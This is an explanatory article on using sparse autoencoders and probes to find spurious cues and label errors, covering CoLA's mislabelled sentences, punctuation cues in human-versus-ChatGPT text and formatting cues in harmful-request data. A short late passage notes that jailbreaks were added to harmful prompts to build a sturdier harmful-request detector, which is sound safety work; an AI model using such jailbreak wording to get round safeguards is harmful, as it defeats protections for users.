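# Finding and removing spurious correlations and label errors with sparse autoencoders

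## Sparse autoencoders, probes and the meaning of "without labels"

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into wolves and dogs. It learns from examples that each carry a label giving their class. Two faults in this training data can mislead it. One is a spurious correlation, where a cue tends to occur with a label but isn't part of what the label means. If most of the wolves in the training photographs stand in snow, a classifier can score well by detecting snow, but it will then classify a husky in snow as a wolf. The other is a label error, where an example has the wrong label, such as a photograph of a husky labelled "wolf".

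Spurious correlations occur in serious applications. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) mentions the wolf classifier, a classifier that predicted "horse" from a copyright tag in the corner of the picture, and a pneumonia classifier that relied on hospital-specific markers on chest X-rays instead of the state of the lungs. Ordinary test scores usually don't reveal the problem because the test data contain the same cue.

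Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer one way to look for both spurious correlations and label errors. An SAE is a network that rewrites the internal state of another network as a short list of components, many of which a person can name. Researchers built SAEs to study language models, and some have since used them to inspect datasets. If a component that means "snow" appears for nearly every wolf photo and hardly any dog photo, a person reading the list may notice the problem without having suspected it. Papers often describe this approach as unsupervised, or as working without labels of some sort, but these terms are used for several different claims.

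### Activation vectors and how an SAE rewrites them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token. The vector holds what the network has computed about the token and the text before it. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) notes that a simple linear calculation on the vector gives a word's part of speech. Reading the vector one number at a time works much less well, because a single number tends to rise for many unrelated concepts.

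An SAE expresses the same vector in other units. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as

x = f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + … + fₘ(x)·vₘ + b + ε(x)

Here x is the activation vector. Each v is a direction, a fixed list of numbers as long as x, and the m directions together form the SAE's dictionary. Each f(x) is the activation of one latent, the amount of that latent's direction in the sum. The bias b is a constant vector, and the error term ε(x) is the part of x that the other terms leave out. The SAE's encoder computes the activations by multiplying x by a table of learned weights, adding a constant to each result and replacing negative results with zero. On any one input, most activations are exactly zero.

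In an invented example, a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of five directions reconstructs the vector x = (2.0, 2.5, 2.0). Two latents are active, one with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and activation 3, the other with direction (0, 0, 1) and activation 2. The sum of these directions, weighted by their activations, is (1.8, 2.4, 2.0). Adding a bias of (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) gives the reconstruction (1.9, 2.5, 2.1), which leaves an error term of (0.1, 0, −0.1).

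Training adjusts the weights and directions to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁(x) + … + fₘ(x))

The left-hand term is the squared size of the error in the reconstruction x̂. The right-hand term is a sparsity penalty that grows with the total activation, and λ sets its weight. With λ at 0.1, the value Marks and colleagues used, the error adds 0.02 to the example's loss and the two active latents add 0.5. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest activations.

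Marks and colleagues trained SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small open language model, on about 2 billion tokens from The Pile, a public text collection. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as there are numbers in the vector it reconstructs. For the vector that passes from layer to layer, an average of 54 to 108 latents were active per token, depending on the layer, and the reconstructions accounted for 85 to 96% of the variance.

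The loss has no term that rewards meaningful latents. Researchers usually expect them anyway because a large body of text contains many concepts but any single sentence contains only a few, so giving each concept its own direction should be an efficient way to encode text sparsely. This works fairly well in practice. Crowdworkers recruited by Marks and colleagues rated latents as significantly more interpretable than the network's neurons.

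Two flaws in SAEs matter for anyone who wants to remove a cue. Removal is done by ablation, which sets a latent's activation to zero (or to its average) so that later computation cannot use it. The first flaw is that ablating latents leaves the error term in place, and that term contains more than noise. Deleting it from the main vector badly disrupted the models that Marks and colleagues studied. The second is that a concept can be spread over several latents. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for SAEs, describes a latent for words beginning with S that might be active on 95% of such words but not on the rest, because more specific latents have absorbed them. Ablating a single "snow" latent may therefore leave much of the model's information about snow intact.

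### How a latent gets its name

Training produces a numbered list of latents without descriptions. A latent gets its name from the texts on which it is most active. Suppose a researcher looks up latent 4217 and finds the following (the texts and numbers are invented).

| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| Drifts closed the pass for three days. | 7.9 |
| She brushed the snow off the windscreen. | 7.4 |
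| Fresh powder on every run by morning. | 6.8 |
| Roadworks closed the pass for three days. | 0 |
| She brushed the crumbs off the table. | 0 |

"Snow" is the obvious name for this latent. The two texts with zero activation rule out mountain roads and brushing as explanations. The latent also doesn't just detect the word "snow", which occurs in only one of the three active texts.

An SAE can have a million latents, too many for people to read through, so researchers usually have a language model describe them (automatic interpretation). For each latent, the model receives texts with high activation, often alongside texts with low activation, and describes what the high-activation texts share. In the version Karvonen and colleagues use, the model then predicts from its description which texts in a new set, including random ones, will activate the latent. The accuracy of those predictions is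 the latent's interpretability score.

The descriptions can be wrong. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a latent that picked out places in Italy almost perfectly but was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". A subtler case was a latent for mentions of living rooms. Its description was accurate for the English texts but too broad, because the latent was active on the English phrase and not at all on the French one.

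### Probes, AUC and the choice of latents

A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input. Usually it is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A dense probe uses the whole activation vector. An SAE probe uses the activations of selected latents, so each weight belongs to a named latent. This makes the probe easier to interpret, but Peng and colleagues point out that the SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the original vector, so a probe on the latents has less information to use.

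A common metric for probes is the AUC, the chance that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. If two wolves score 0.9 and 0.4 and two dogs score 0.6 and 0.2, the wolf has the higher score in three of the four wolf-dog pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, the AUC does not depend on the threshold between "wolf" and "dog".

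To build an SAE probe, somebody has to pick a handful of latents out of thousands. Kantamneni and colleagues, who compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on 113 two-class datasets, used a rule that recurs throughout this literature. For each latent i they computed

dᵢ = | average of fᵢ over class 1 − average of fᵢ over class 0 |

and kept the k latents with the largest difference, with k at 16 for probes that a person could easily read and 128 for better performance. They then fitted a logistic regression to those k activations, taken at the last token of each text.

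An invented set of photo captions, sorted into wolves and dogs, shows how the rule works. The snow latent averages 5.1 on the wolf captions and 0.4 on the dog captions, a difference of 4.7. A latent for wild animals averages 3.0 and 0.8, a difference of 2.2. The rule therefore ranks snow first, although snow has nothing to do with what a wolf is. This is a defect for someone who wants a trustworthy wolf detector, but it makes the rule useful for checking the dataset, because it reveals that snow is correlated with the wolf label.

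The rule cannot show that snow is the wrong kind of evidence, and neither can any other statistic computed from the labels alone. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, defines a spurious correlation as any pair of a label y and an attribute a for which P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y), meaning that the attribute changes the probability of the label, whether or not anyone has recorded the attribute. Snow and a wolf's long legs both meet that condition, so deciding which is legitimate evidence requires information from outside the data. *UNMASK* also distinguishes the cues present in a dataset from the smaller number that a trained classifier uses. A large difference in average activation is evidence only that the cue is present. Showing that the classifier depends on it requires an intervention, such as ablating the latent and checking whether the predictions change.

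### Four kinds of information

Claims to work "without labels" can concern any of four things: unlabelled data for training the SAE, class labels, confound labels, and outside judgement.

SAE training uses only unlabelled data. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023), one of the early papers on the technique, states that it "requires only unlabelled model activations". This claim covers building the dictionary but not what people later do with it.

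The next step needs class labels, because comparing the average activation of two classes requires knowing which examples belong to each. Nearly every method for finding or removing cues with an SAE relies on these labels. One exception is *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which searched a collection of texts for pairs of latents that had unrelated meanings but often occurred together. It selected the pairs without using classes.

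A confound label marks whether an example contains the spurious cue, in this case snow. Combined with the class label, it sorts the examples into four groups: wolves with snow, wolves without snow, dogs with snow and dogs without snow. Well-established correction methods need these labels for at least some examples. Group DRO, for example, trains a classifier to do as well as possible on whichever group it currently handles worst. Delzer and Bender observe that confound labels are rarely available in practice.

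Marks and colleagues work without "disambiguating" labels, meaning that the cue and the class always coincide in their training set. The set has no examples that separate the two, such as a wolf without snow, so a confound label would only repeat the class label. In their method, SHIFT, a person inspects the latents a classifier relies on and ablates the irrelevant ones. They use confound labels only to test the result and to build reference classifiers for comparison.

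In SHIFT, a person supplies the outside judgement, while in other methods a language model does. This judgement replaces the confound labels, but it is easy to overlook because it isn't a column in the dataset. Someone who already knows that weather has no bearing on species can apply that knowledge once per latent instead of once per photograph, which takes much less work if the latent's description is right.

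Other methods besides SAEs also work without confound labels. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) applies a fixed disturbance to the inputs of a trained classifier and records which predictions flip. Examples that go against the spurious cue flip far more often, because the classifier has fitted them individually instead of by a shared rule. On Waterbirds, a standard set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, rebalancing the training data with the examples found this way raised worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst) from 57.3% to 80.8%. Using true group labels gave 85.8%. The method produces a list of suspect examples but doesn't identify the cue.

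| Method | Unlabelled data for an SAE | Class labels | Confound labels | Outside judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT (Marks and colleagues) | yes | yes | for testing and reference classifiers | a person sorts the latents |
| Reading an SAE probe (Kantamneni and colleagues) | yes | yes | no | a person or language model interprets the latents |
| Search for latent pairs (Jiang and colleagues) | yes | no | no | descriptions of the latents |
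| Perturbation test (Kumar) | no | yes | for testing and a reference run | none |
| Group DRO | no | yes | yes | none beyond the labels |

### What a simpler method would need to know

Whether an SAE contributed anything in a given case depends on whether a simpler method could have found or removed the same thing, and on what information that method would have needed beforehand.

In the wolf captions, counting words by class would find "snow" with no more information than the SAE probe had. It would work less well if the captions used varied terms such as "drifts", "powder" and "frozen lakes", each only a few times. A language model could also read a batch of captions from each class and list the differences. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest running a dense probe over a large body of ordinary text and reading the passages that score highest. This also doesn't require suspecting a particular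 correlation in advance, though it gives a single blended direction where the SAE gives separate features. Group DRO is different because someone must think of snow before anyone can label the photographs for it.

Whether SAEs are useful is still disputed, and Peng and colleagues base their case for them on this difference in prior knowledge. Simpler methods have generally done better when the concept is an input, as in "does this text mention dogs?". Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs have an advantage when the concept is the output, as in "what separates these two piles of text?", because the dictionary supplies a list of candidates that nobody had to write. They add that once a candidate has a name, a person can label the data for it directly and check it without the SAE. An unreliable latent therefore does less harm in finding a concept than in removing one, because removal ablates the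 latent itself.

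## Mislabelled sentences in a grammar dataset

The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) is a collection of English sentences, each labelled as grammatically acceptable or not. It is part of GLUE, a set of tests that researchers have long used to compare language models. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect bad grammar but was active on many sentences that CoLA labels grammatical. They suspected that these labels were wrong.

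CoLA's sentences and labels come from published work in linguistics. Linguists support their theories with example sentences and, by convention, put an asterisk before the ones that speakers reject. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018), which introduced the dataset, reports that character recognition in the source PDFs sometimes changed a sentence or lost the original judgment. If an asterisk is lost, an ungrammatical sentence is labelled grammatical.

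### The latent and the sentences it picked out

Kantamneni and colleagues used Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, and an SAE with about a million latents. Latent 369585 alone separated CoLA's two classes with a test AUC of 0.76. The researchers then looked at the sentences where this latent conflicted with the label. Later they did the same for a logistic regression trained with CoLA's labels on the whole activation vector. The table below combines the five strongest conflicts for each method. A dash means the sentence wasn't among that method's five.

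| Sentence labelled grammatical | Activation of latent 369585 | Probability of "ungrammatical" from logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| I don't remember what all I said? | 23.09 | – |
| Aphrodite said he would free the animals and free the animals he will | 15.87 | – |
| Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did. | 14.92 | – |
| An example of these substances be tobacco. | 14.85 | 0.893 |
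| He will can go | 14.43 | – |
| Rub the cloth on the baby torn. | – | 0.933 |
| In front of them happen. | – | 0.926 |
| Who did you give pictures of to friends of? | – | 0.911 |
| Susan hopes herself to sleep. | – | 0.890 |

Both lists contain sentences that hardly any speaker of standard English would accept, such as "He will can go" and "In front of them happen". The lists share only one sentence, so the two methods find the same kind of problem in mostly different examples. Kantamneni and colleagues call most sentences in both lists truly ungrammatical and conclude that either method would have led them to suspect CoLA's labels.

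However, the latent's list is less convincing than it looks. The Gilgamesh sentence is good English that moves a verb phrase to the front for emphasis, as in "she said she would win, and win she did". The Aphrodite sentence does the same, with a slightly awkward change of tense. "What all" is normal in some American dialects, although the question mark is out of place. The logistic regression's list looks at least as good, but nine sentences in total are too few to rank the methods.

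### Three language models as judges

To estimate how common the errors are, Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B) whether each of 1,000 random CoLA sentences was acceptable. They used the majority vote as the clean label. It contradicted CoLA's label for 25% of the sentences, including every sentence in the table above.

The CoLA team had run a similar check with native speakers, whose majority verdict contradicted 13% of the labels. Chance doesn't explain the difference between this figure and the language models' figure. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 8 to 18% for the native speakers, who judged 200 sentences, and 22 to 28% for the models, which judged 1,000. The native speakers and the models seem to have applied different standards.

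The instructions given to the language models may account for part of the gap. In the first version of the experiment, the researchers asked the models whether a sentence had both correct grammar and proper punctuation, including a full stop at the end. They chose this wording because the models made basic mistakes when asked only about acceptability, such as accepting sentences without full stops. But a missing full stop doesn't affect whether a sentence is acceptable in the linguist's sense. "He will can go" and the Aphrodite sentence both lack one, so they would have failed under this prompt even with perfect syntax. If the published 25% comes from the same wording, some unknown part of it consists of punctuation faults.

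A majority vote also helps less when the judges make the same mistakes. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 97% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 90% of the time, the same as one judge. Language models learn from largely similar text, so they may well share a tendency to reject rare constructions. The vote rejected the Gilgamesh sentence, probably for this reason.

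The language models rejected CoLA's label for 250 of the 1,000 sentences. If the human rate of 13% also holds for these 1,000 sentences, people would reject at most 130 of those 250 labels, and the human majority would agree with CoLA on at least 120. The 13% also includes disagreements that aren't mistakes. The CoLA team estimated that character-recognition errors affected 1 to 2% of the sentences, and attributed the remaining 11 points or so to missing context or to real differences in dialect between the linguist and the annotators.

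Datasets in other languages show similar levels of disagreement. *JCoLA* (2023), a Japanese counterpart of CoLA, had crowdworkers judge 200 sentences from the main part of its dataset. Their majority vote matched 79.5% of the labels, and individual workers matched 75.9%. The paper treated this result as a reference for the highest accuracy a model could be expected to reach, and did not conclude that a fifth of the labels were wrong. For a second part of the dataset, it instead deleted the 380 of 1,751 sentences where the majority vote and the label differed.

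It isn't clear whose judgement should count. *RuCoLA* (2022), CoLA's Russian counterpart, describes the choice between expert and ordinary speakers as an open question, partly because training in linguistics can bias judgements. CoLA's labels come from linguists, who often choose examples because they are borderline. When a majority vote disagrees with a linguist, the label may therefore be wrong or the sentence may be hard, and the 25% figure includes both cases.

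On the other hand, human checks can miss errors. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), a study that used language models to look for label errors, two experts annotated examples independently, without seeing the original label or the model's answer. They then discussed their disagreements and resolved nearly all of them. Of the labels they changed at that stage, 69.3% changed in the same direction, which the researchers took as a sign that contradictions are hard to spot at first. Speakers reading quickly through a list of sentences may likewise overlook a grammatical slip, in which case 13% is too low.

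A blind human review of this kind would have tested the latent better than the vote did, and it needn't have taken long. In *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (2026), two Luxembourgish speakers each spent six hours checking 500 sentences that language models had already judged. They agreed on 414 and settled the rest by discussion. At that pace, two people could review the 250 contested CoLA sentences in about three hours each.

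### What the score on the contested sentences means

Kantamneni and colleagues trained three classifiers on CoLA's original labels: a logistic regression on the whole activation vector, an SAE probe on 128 latents, and a classifier that used only latent 369585. They tested them on held-out sentences, counting the language models' vote as correct. All three classifiers and CoLA's own labels had about the same accuracy. But on the sentences where the vote contradicted CoLA, the single latent did best, the 128-latent probe came second, and the logistic regression did considerably worse.

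The SAE's apparent advantage has to be judged together with its score on the other sentences, because the contested sentences are by definition the ones where CoLA's label counts as wrong. A classifier that copied CoLA perfectly would get none of them right, and any classifier scores higher on them the more often its predictions differ from CoLA's labels.

Since the vote rejects 25% of the labels, CoLA itself scores 75%. Let a be a classifier's accuracy on the contested quarter and b its accuracy on the other three quarters. If it also scores 75% overall, then

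0.25·a + 0.75·b = 0.75, so b = 1 − a/3

Every three-point gain on the contested sentences therefore comes with a one-point loss on the others. There are three times as many of the other sentences, so the gain and the loss cancel exactly. The table shows the effect on 1,000 sentences at several illustrative values of a.

| Accuracy on the 250 contested sentences | Right among the 250 | Right among the other 750 | Accuracy on the other 750 | Agreement with CoLA's labels |
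|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 750 | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 50 | 700 | 93.3% | 90% |
| 50% | 125 | 625 | 83.3% | 75% |
| 80% | 200 | 550 | 73.3% | 60% |

A classifier that gets half of the contested sentences right must get 83.3% of the rest right to be as accurate about grammar as a copy of CoLA's labels. At that rate, it corrects 125 of the labels but misjudges 125 sentences that CoLA labels correctly.

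The calculation does leave one possible advantage, for someone who wants to find label errors. Suppose that person reviews every sentence where the classifier's verdict differs from CoLA's label. In the 50% row, the list has 250 sentences, of which 125 are errors according to the vote and 125 are false alarms. In the 20% row, it has 100 sentences, of which 50 are errors. Whenever a classifier's overall accuracy equals that of the labels, exactly half of its disagreements are real errors, whatever the value of a. A random list would contain 25%. So the latent's higher score on the contested sentences means that it produces a longer list of suspects with about the same proportion of real errors. (Since the accuracies were only about equal, the proportion could be somewhat above or below half.)

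A longer list isn't necessarily better, because a person could lengthen the logistic regression's list by lowering the probability threshold for flagging a sentence. A fair comparison would count the real errors in lists of equal length, such as the 100 strongest suspects from each method. Kantamneni and colleagues did not report this comparison for CoLA, so we can't tell from the experiment which method is better at finding errors.

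Mistakes in the vote make the score even harder to interpret. If the human majority rejects at most 130 labels per 1,000, a classifier that matched human judgement on every sentence would get at most 52% of the contested sentences right. To score higher, it would have to match the language models where they differ from people. Latent 369585 also comes from a language model, so some of its success may reflect tendencies it shares with the judges.

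The latent's AUC of 0.76 doesn't by itself show that the latent is a poor grammar detector. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random and the two classes are equally common, even a perfect detector reaches an AUC of only 0.75 against those labels. But an excellent detector would have scored close to 100% against the vote, and the latent scored roughly 75%, about the same as CoLA's labels. Either the latent is a mediocre grammar detector, or the vote is a poor standard of grammar, or both.

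The single latent probably departed from the labels more than the other classifiers because it had so few parameters to adjust. A classifier with one latent learns little more than a threshold, while the SAE probe has 128 weights and the logistic regression has about 3,500, one for each number in the activation vector. A classifier with more weights can fit its training labels more closely, including the wrong ones. The order of the three results on the contested sentences matches the order of the classifiers' sizes.

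That flexibility is harmful when the labels are wrong but useful when they record something subtle. If linguists consistently accept sentences like the one about Gilgamesh, a classifier with thousands of weights can learn that fronted verb phrases are acceptable. A single latent can't learn this, so it will keep flagging such sentences. On the contested sentences, the vote counts this in the latent's favour.

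One could also test the explanation by size without an SAE, by restricting an ordinary classifier to a few directions. For example, one could first compress the activations with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which they vary most. Kantamneni and colleagues used PCA followed by logistic regression as a baseline elsewhere in their study, but on the contested sentences they compared the SAE classifiers only with the full logistic regression. If a small PCA classifier did as well as the latent, the advantage would come from simplicity, and the SAE would be one of several ways to get it.

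### Finding label errors without an SAE

The usual methods for finding label errors need a classifier and the existing labels. The simplest ranks examples by held-out loss. One trains a classifier on part of the data, applies it to the rest and computes for each example

loss = −ln(probability the classifier gives to the existing label)

Examples with the highest loss go to the top of the review list. The logistic regression's list in the table of CoLA sentences nearly follows this method already, because sorting sentences with the same label by loss gives the same order as sorting them by the probability of the other label. The sentence about rubbing the cloth has a probability of 0.933 for "ungrammatical", which leaves 0.067 for its existing label and gives a loss of 2.70. The sentence about Susan hoping herself to sleep has a loss of 2.21. The only other requirement is that the classifier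 must not have trained on the sentences it ranks.

Confident learning, a method that Curtis Northcutt and co-authors developed, adds a rule for deciding which examples count as errors. It starts with held-out probabilities for every example, usually from cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn at being held out. For each class j, it then computes a threshold

tⱼ = average probability of class j over the examples labelled j

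and counts an example labelled i as a likely member of class j if its probability for j is at least tⱼ. If several classes qualify, the most probable one wins. Examples whose likely class differs from their label are the suspects, and their number gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong and in which direction.

In an invented example, sentences labelled ungrammatical have an average probability of 0.60 for "ungrammatical", and sentences labelled grammatical average 0.80 for "grammatical". These averages are the thresholds for the two classes. A sentence labelled grammatical is flagged as a possible label error if its probability for "ungrammatical" is 0.93, but not if it is 0.55, even though the classifier still rates "ungrammatical" as slightly more likely. The thresholds differ because classifiers are often more confident about one class than another, and a fixed cut-off of 0.5 would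 then flag too many examples of the class they are less sure about.

Confident learning works with the probabilities of any classifier, including an SAE probe. A fair test of the latent would therefore be to apply confident learning to both an SAE probe and an ordinary probe, and have people check the top suspects from each. Kantamneni and colleagues did not do this, but their comparison shows that an ordinary probe raises the same suspicion about CoLA's labels, which matters most for judging whether the SAE was necessary.

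A third option is to have a language model relabel the data, which is how the experiment obtained its clean labels. If the vote that produced those labels is reliable enough to evaluate the latent, it could also be used to find the errors directly, without the latent or a probe. Otherwise, there is no good evidence that the latent found errors beyond the clear examples.

Relabelling by machine can replace one set of errors with another. *Detecting Label Errors in Token Classification Data* (2022) compared two corrected versions of CoNLL-2003, a dataset of names in text that originally labelled "China" as a person in one sentence. People had corrected one version by hand, and algorithms had made most of the corrections in the other. Many of the algorithmic corrections were wrong, and many real errors remained. The paper recommends using software to flag likely errors and leaving the decision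 to human reviewers. For CoLA, that would mean having people review the 250 contested labels instead of replacing them with the vote.

A related claim is that classifiers built from a few meaningful SAE latents should learn better from bad labels, because they have less room to fit the errors. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping between 0 and 50% of the training labels and measuring performance on unchanged test labels. Averaged over their datasets, the 128-latent SAE probe was no better than logistic regression at any noise level. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the two lead researchers explain that their early results looked more promising, but they had been picking the best method by its test score. When they chose by validation score, as someone without the test labels would have to, they couldn't reliably tell whether the SAE probe or the baseline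 would do better, and they concluded that the earlier wins were probably chance.

Randomly flipped labels only partly resemble CoLA's real errors, which probably cluster around particular constructions and dialects. A classifier can average out random errors but will learn systematic ones as if they were rules. The noise experiment therefore doesn't rule out an SAE advantage on real label errors, but it removes the general argument for expecting one.

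Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, reports the opposite result for detecting personal information in text. SAE probes beat other methods on this task when the training labels contained errors. This is weaker evidence than an average over many datasets, because it covers a single task and Goodfire has a stake in the technique. Both results can be true, since Kantamneni and colleagues also found individual datasets on which SAE probes did better.

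Peng and colleagues distinguish between concepts that a method takes as input and concepts that it produces as output, which explains why the SAE added so little here. CoLA's labels are about grammar, so the concept was known before anyone used the SAE, and the latent's name, "ungrammatical text", repeated one of the class labels. Reviewers also don't need a named latent to recognise a label error, because they can read the sentence. The SAE helped by drawing attention to the problem. The two lead researchers say that its latents made the errors more immediately obvious, and that existing tools for browsing latents made this sort of investigation considerably easier.

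For a dataset much larger than CoLA, a probe could still be a better choice than relabelling with a language model because it costs less. Goodfire found that probes cost 10 to 500 times less than typical setups that use a language model as judge, with comparable accuracy on personal information. It also found that a probe on a small model's activations scored 96%, while the same model scored 51% when asked directly for its answer. Probes save money by reading activations instead of generating answers, so an ordinary logistic regression should offer the same saving.

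## Punctuation and formatting cues in text datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues found a spurious correlation in a dataset of texts written by people and by ChatGPT-3.5, where the task is to tell which is which. A single latent, number 105150, separated the two kinds of text with an AUC of 0.82. It was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation.

### Full stops and trailing spaces

Since punctuation has little to do with the content of the texts, the researchers suspected a spurious cue. They tallied the last tokens of the texts and found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often in a space. A trailing space is invisible, so a person reading through the examples wouldn't notice it. The space probably comes from how the human texts were collected or split, not from how people write.

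The cue was so effective partly because these probes use only the activations at a text's last token. For a latent that is active on full stops, the activation there simply records whether the text ends in one. Suppose that the latent is either on or off, that a share p of AI texts end in a full stop, and that a share q of human texts do. A random AI text outranks a random human text if only the AI text ends in a full stop, and a tie counts as half. So

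AUC = p(1 − q) + ½·[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + ½·(p − q)

If the latent were simply on or off, an AUC of 0.82 would correspond to a gap of 64 percentage points, such as 90% of AI texts against 26% of human texts. This is a rough estimate because the real latent varies in strength, but the endings of AI and human texts must have differed greatly.

The latent's automatic description was "statistical or numerical data and measurements". Someone who relied on it would have looked for numbers in ChatGPT's writing and missed the full stops. The researchers found the cue by looking at the tokens where the latent was active.

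Kantamneni and colleagues found latent 105150 through a systematic search. For each dataset, they took the 128 latents with the largest difference between the classes, tested each one alone as a classifier, and had GPT-4o describe the best. The table shows some of the latents selected this way that they marked as spurious or potentially spurious, along with one task whose label is text length.

| Task | Automatic description of the best latent | AUC |
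|---|---|---|
| Human or ChatGPT-3.5 | "statistical or numerical data and measurements" | 0.816 |
| Headline from the Obama years | "strings of numbers, often with mathematical notations or identifiers" | 0.782 |
| Headline from the Trump years | "numerical dates and percentages within a political or historical context" | 0.812 |
| News topic (three tasks) | "sections of text related to mathematical or programming notation and expressions" | 0.988 to 0.991 |
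| Whether a text is short | the same latent as for news topics | 1.000 |

The news-topic latent is the most worrying entry. Kantamneni and colleagues classify it as a detector of text length despite its description, and its perfect score on the short-text task supports them. Length can't normally predict a news story's topic almost perfectly, so the examples of the chosen topic were probably processed differently from the rest.

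The result for headlines is less certain. Numbers seem irrelevant to which president was in office, so the researchers listed the latent as potentially spurious, based only on its description. But a year in a headline would be good evidence of when the headline appeared. The description may also be wrong, as it was for the full-stop latent. Settling the question would require counting the numbers in headlines from each period.

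### Running an ordinary probe over general text

Kantamneni and colleagues then asked whether they had needed the SAE to find the full stops. Their baseline applies the idea behind automatic interpretation to an ordinary probe:

1. Train a logistic regression to separate AI texts from human texts, using the whole activation vector at each text's last token.
2. Run the language model over 2.8 million tokens of The Pile and record the activation vector for every token.
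3. Apply the probe's weights to each vector. The score is high where the vector resembles the end of an AI text.
4. Average the scores for each distinct token, leave out tokens that occur fewer than ten times, and sort the rest.

These are seven of the ten highest-scoring tokens:

| Token | Average score | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| The marker that opens every text | 6.89 | 7,625 |
| `!).` | 6.25 | 10 |
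| `Q` | 6.23 | 1,436 |
| `".` | 6.03 | 144 |
| `."` | 5.91 | 975 |
| `.).` | 5.73 | 24 |
| `}$.` | 5.40 | 24 |

Most of the entries are clusters of punctuation that include a full stop, so the ordinary probe had learned the same cue, and a person could discover this without an SAE. However, the researchers made this list after they had already learned from the SAE what to look for. Without that knowledge, a person would have to disregard the opening marker, which is unlike anything in the probe's training data, and the letter Q, which has no obvious connection to ChatGPT. The list also covers only the highest scores, and the trailing space in the human texts would appear, if at all, among the lowest.

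The baseline has more trouble when a dataset contains several cues, because the probe gives each token only one score. Suppose a probe has learned to add 5 points for a full stop and 2 points for a formal tone. In general text, full stops score 7 in formal passages and 5 elsewhere, while the other words in formal passages score 2. Full stops fill the top of the list, and to find the tone cue, a reader would have to notice that the highest-scoring ones come from formal passages. An SAE with a latent for each cue would give each cue its own list. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* acknowledges the problem and predicts that the baseline will fail on datasets where the spurious feature is only the second or third most relevant.

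Cues that are easy to delete can be removed one at a time to find others. One could strip the final punctuation and spaces from every text, train a new probe and run it over the general text again. The top of the new list should then reflect the next strongest cue. Each round takes little compute, since a logistic regression trains quickly. Kantamneni and colleagues did not test whether this matches an SAE, which would require planting several known cues in a dataset and counting how many each method recovers.

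### Questions and brackets in harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team came across formatting cues while testing whether probes built on SAE latents work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data. In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe training the probes to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. The harmful examples came from HarmBench, a collection of requests for testing whether models refuse, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

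When each class comes from a different source, any difference between the sources becomes a cue. The team ranked latents by the difference in average activation between the classes and inspected the top ones. One of the best seemed to detect question marks. The researchers checked the prompts and found that only Alpaca contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction. A probe could therefore gain accuracy by treating questions as harmless. The team also found differences in formatting, such as prompts that ended in a bracket.

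The post describes the cleaning only briefly, as normalising the formatting of the two datasets. Closing brackets are easy to delete, but questions are harder to normalise because removing the question mark leaves the wording of a question. A thorough fix would add harmful questions or remove the harmless ones.

To make the data harder, the team also added jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's safeguards) to some harmful prompts. It wrapped others in innocuous tasks, such as counting the words in the text, and labelled the results harmless. Dangerous vocabulary therefore occurs in both classes, so it is a less reliable cue.

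On the resulting data, the ordinary probe had an AUC of 1.0 in training and above 0.999 on a test set with different sources and new jailbreaks. The SAE probes did worse on the new data, which contributed to the team's decision to do less research on SAEs.

Smith and colleagues add that the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because they had used SAE latents to clean the data that the rival probes trained on. They write that without the cleaning, the ordinary probes would presumably have learned the cues and generalised less well. They don't report a run on the uncleaned data, which would have shown how much the cleaning helped. If the ordinary probe had dropped from 0.999 to 0.9 on the test set, for example, a result that seems to count against the SAE would have been mostly due to it.

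They also think they could plausibly have found the cues without SAEs, given more time, and cite the baseline of Kantamneni and colleagues. Elsewhere in the post they are less confident, saying it isn't clear whether they would ever have noticed the missing questions using only ordinary probes, apart from reading the data by hand. These remarks are compatible because a method for inspecting an ordinary probe exists, but someone whose probe scores almost perfectly has little reason to use it. With an SAE probe, the latents already have names that can be read.

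The SAE also doesn't have to belong to the model that the probe will monitor, because the missing questions are a property of the data. The team suggests checking a dataset with a smaller open model that already has SAEs before training anything on a larger one.

### What word counts find in the same kind of data

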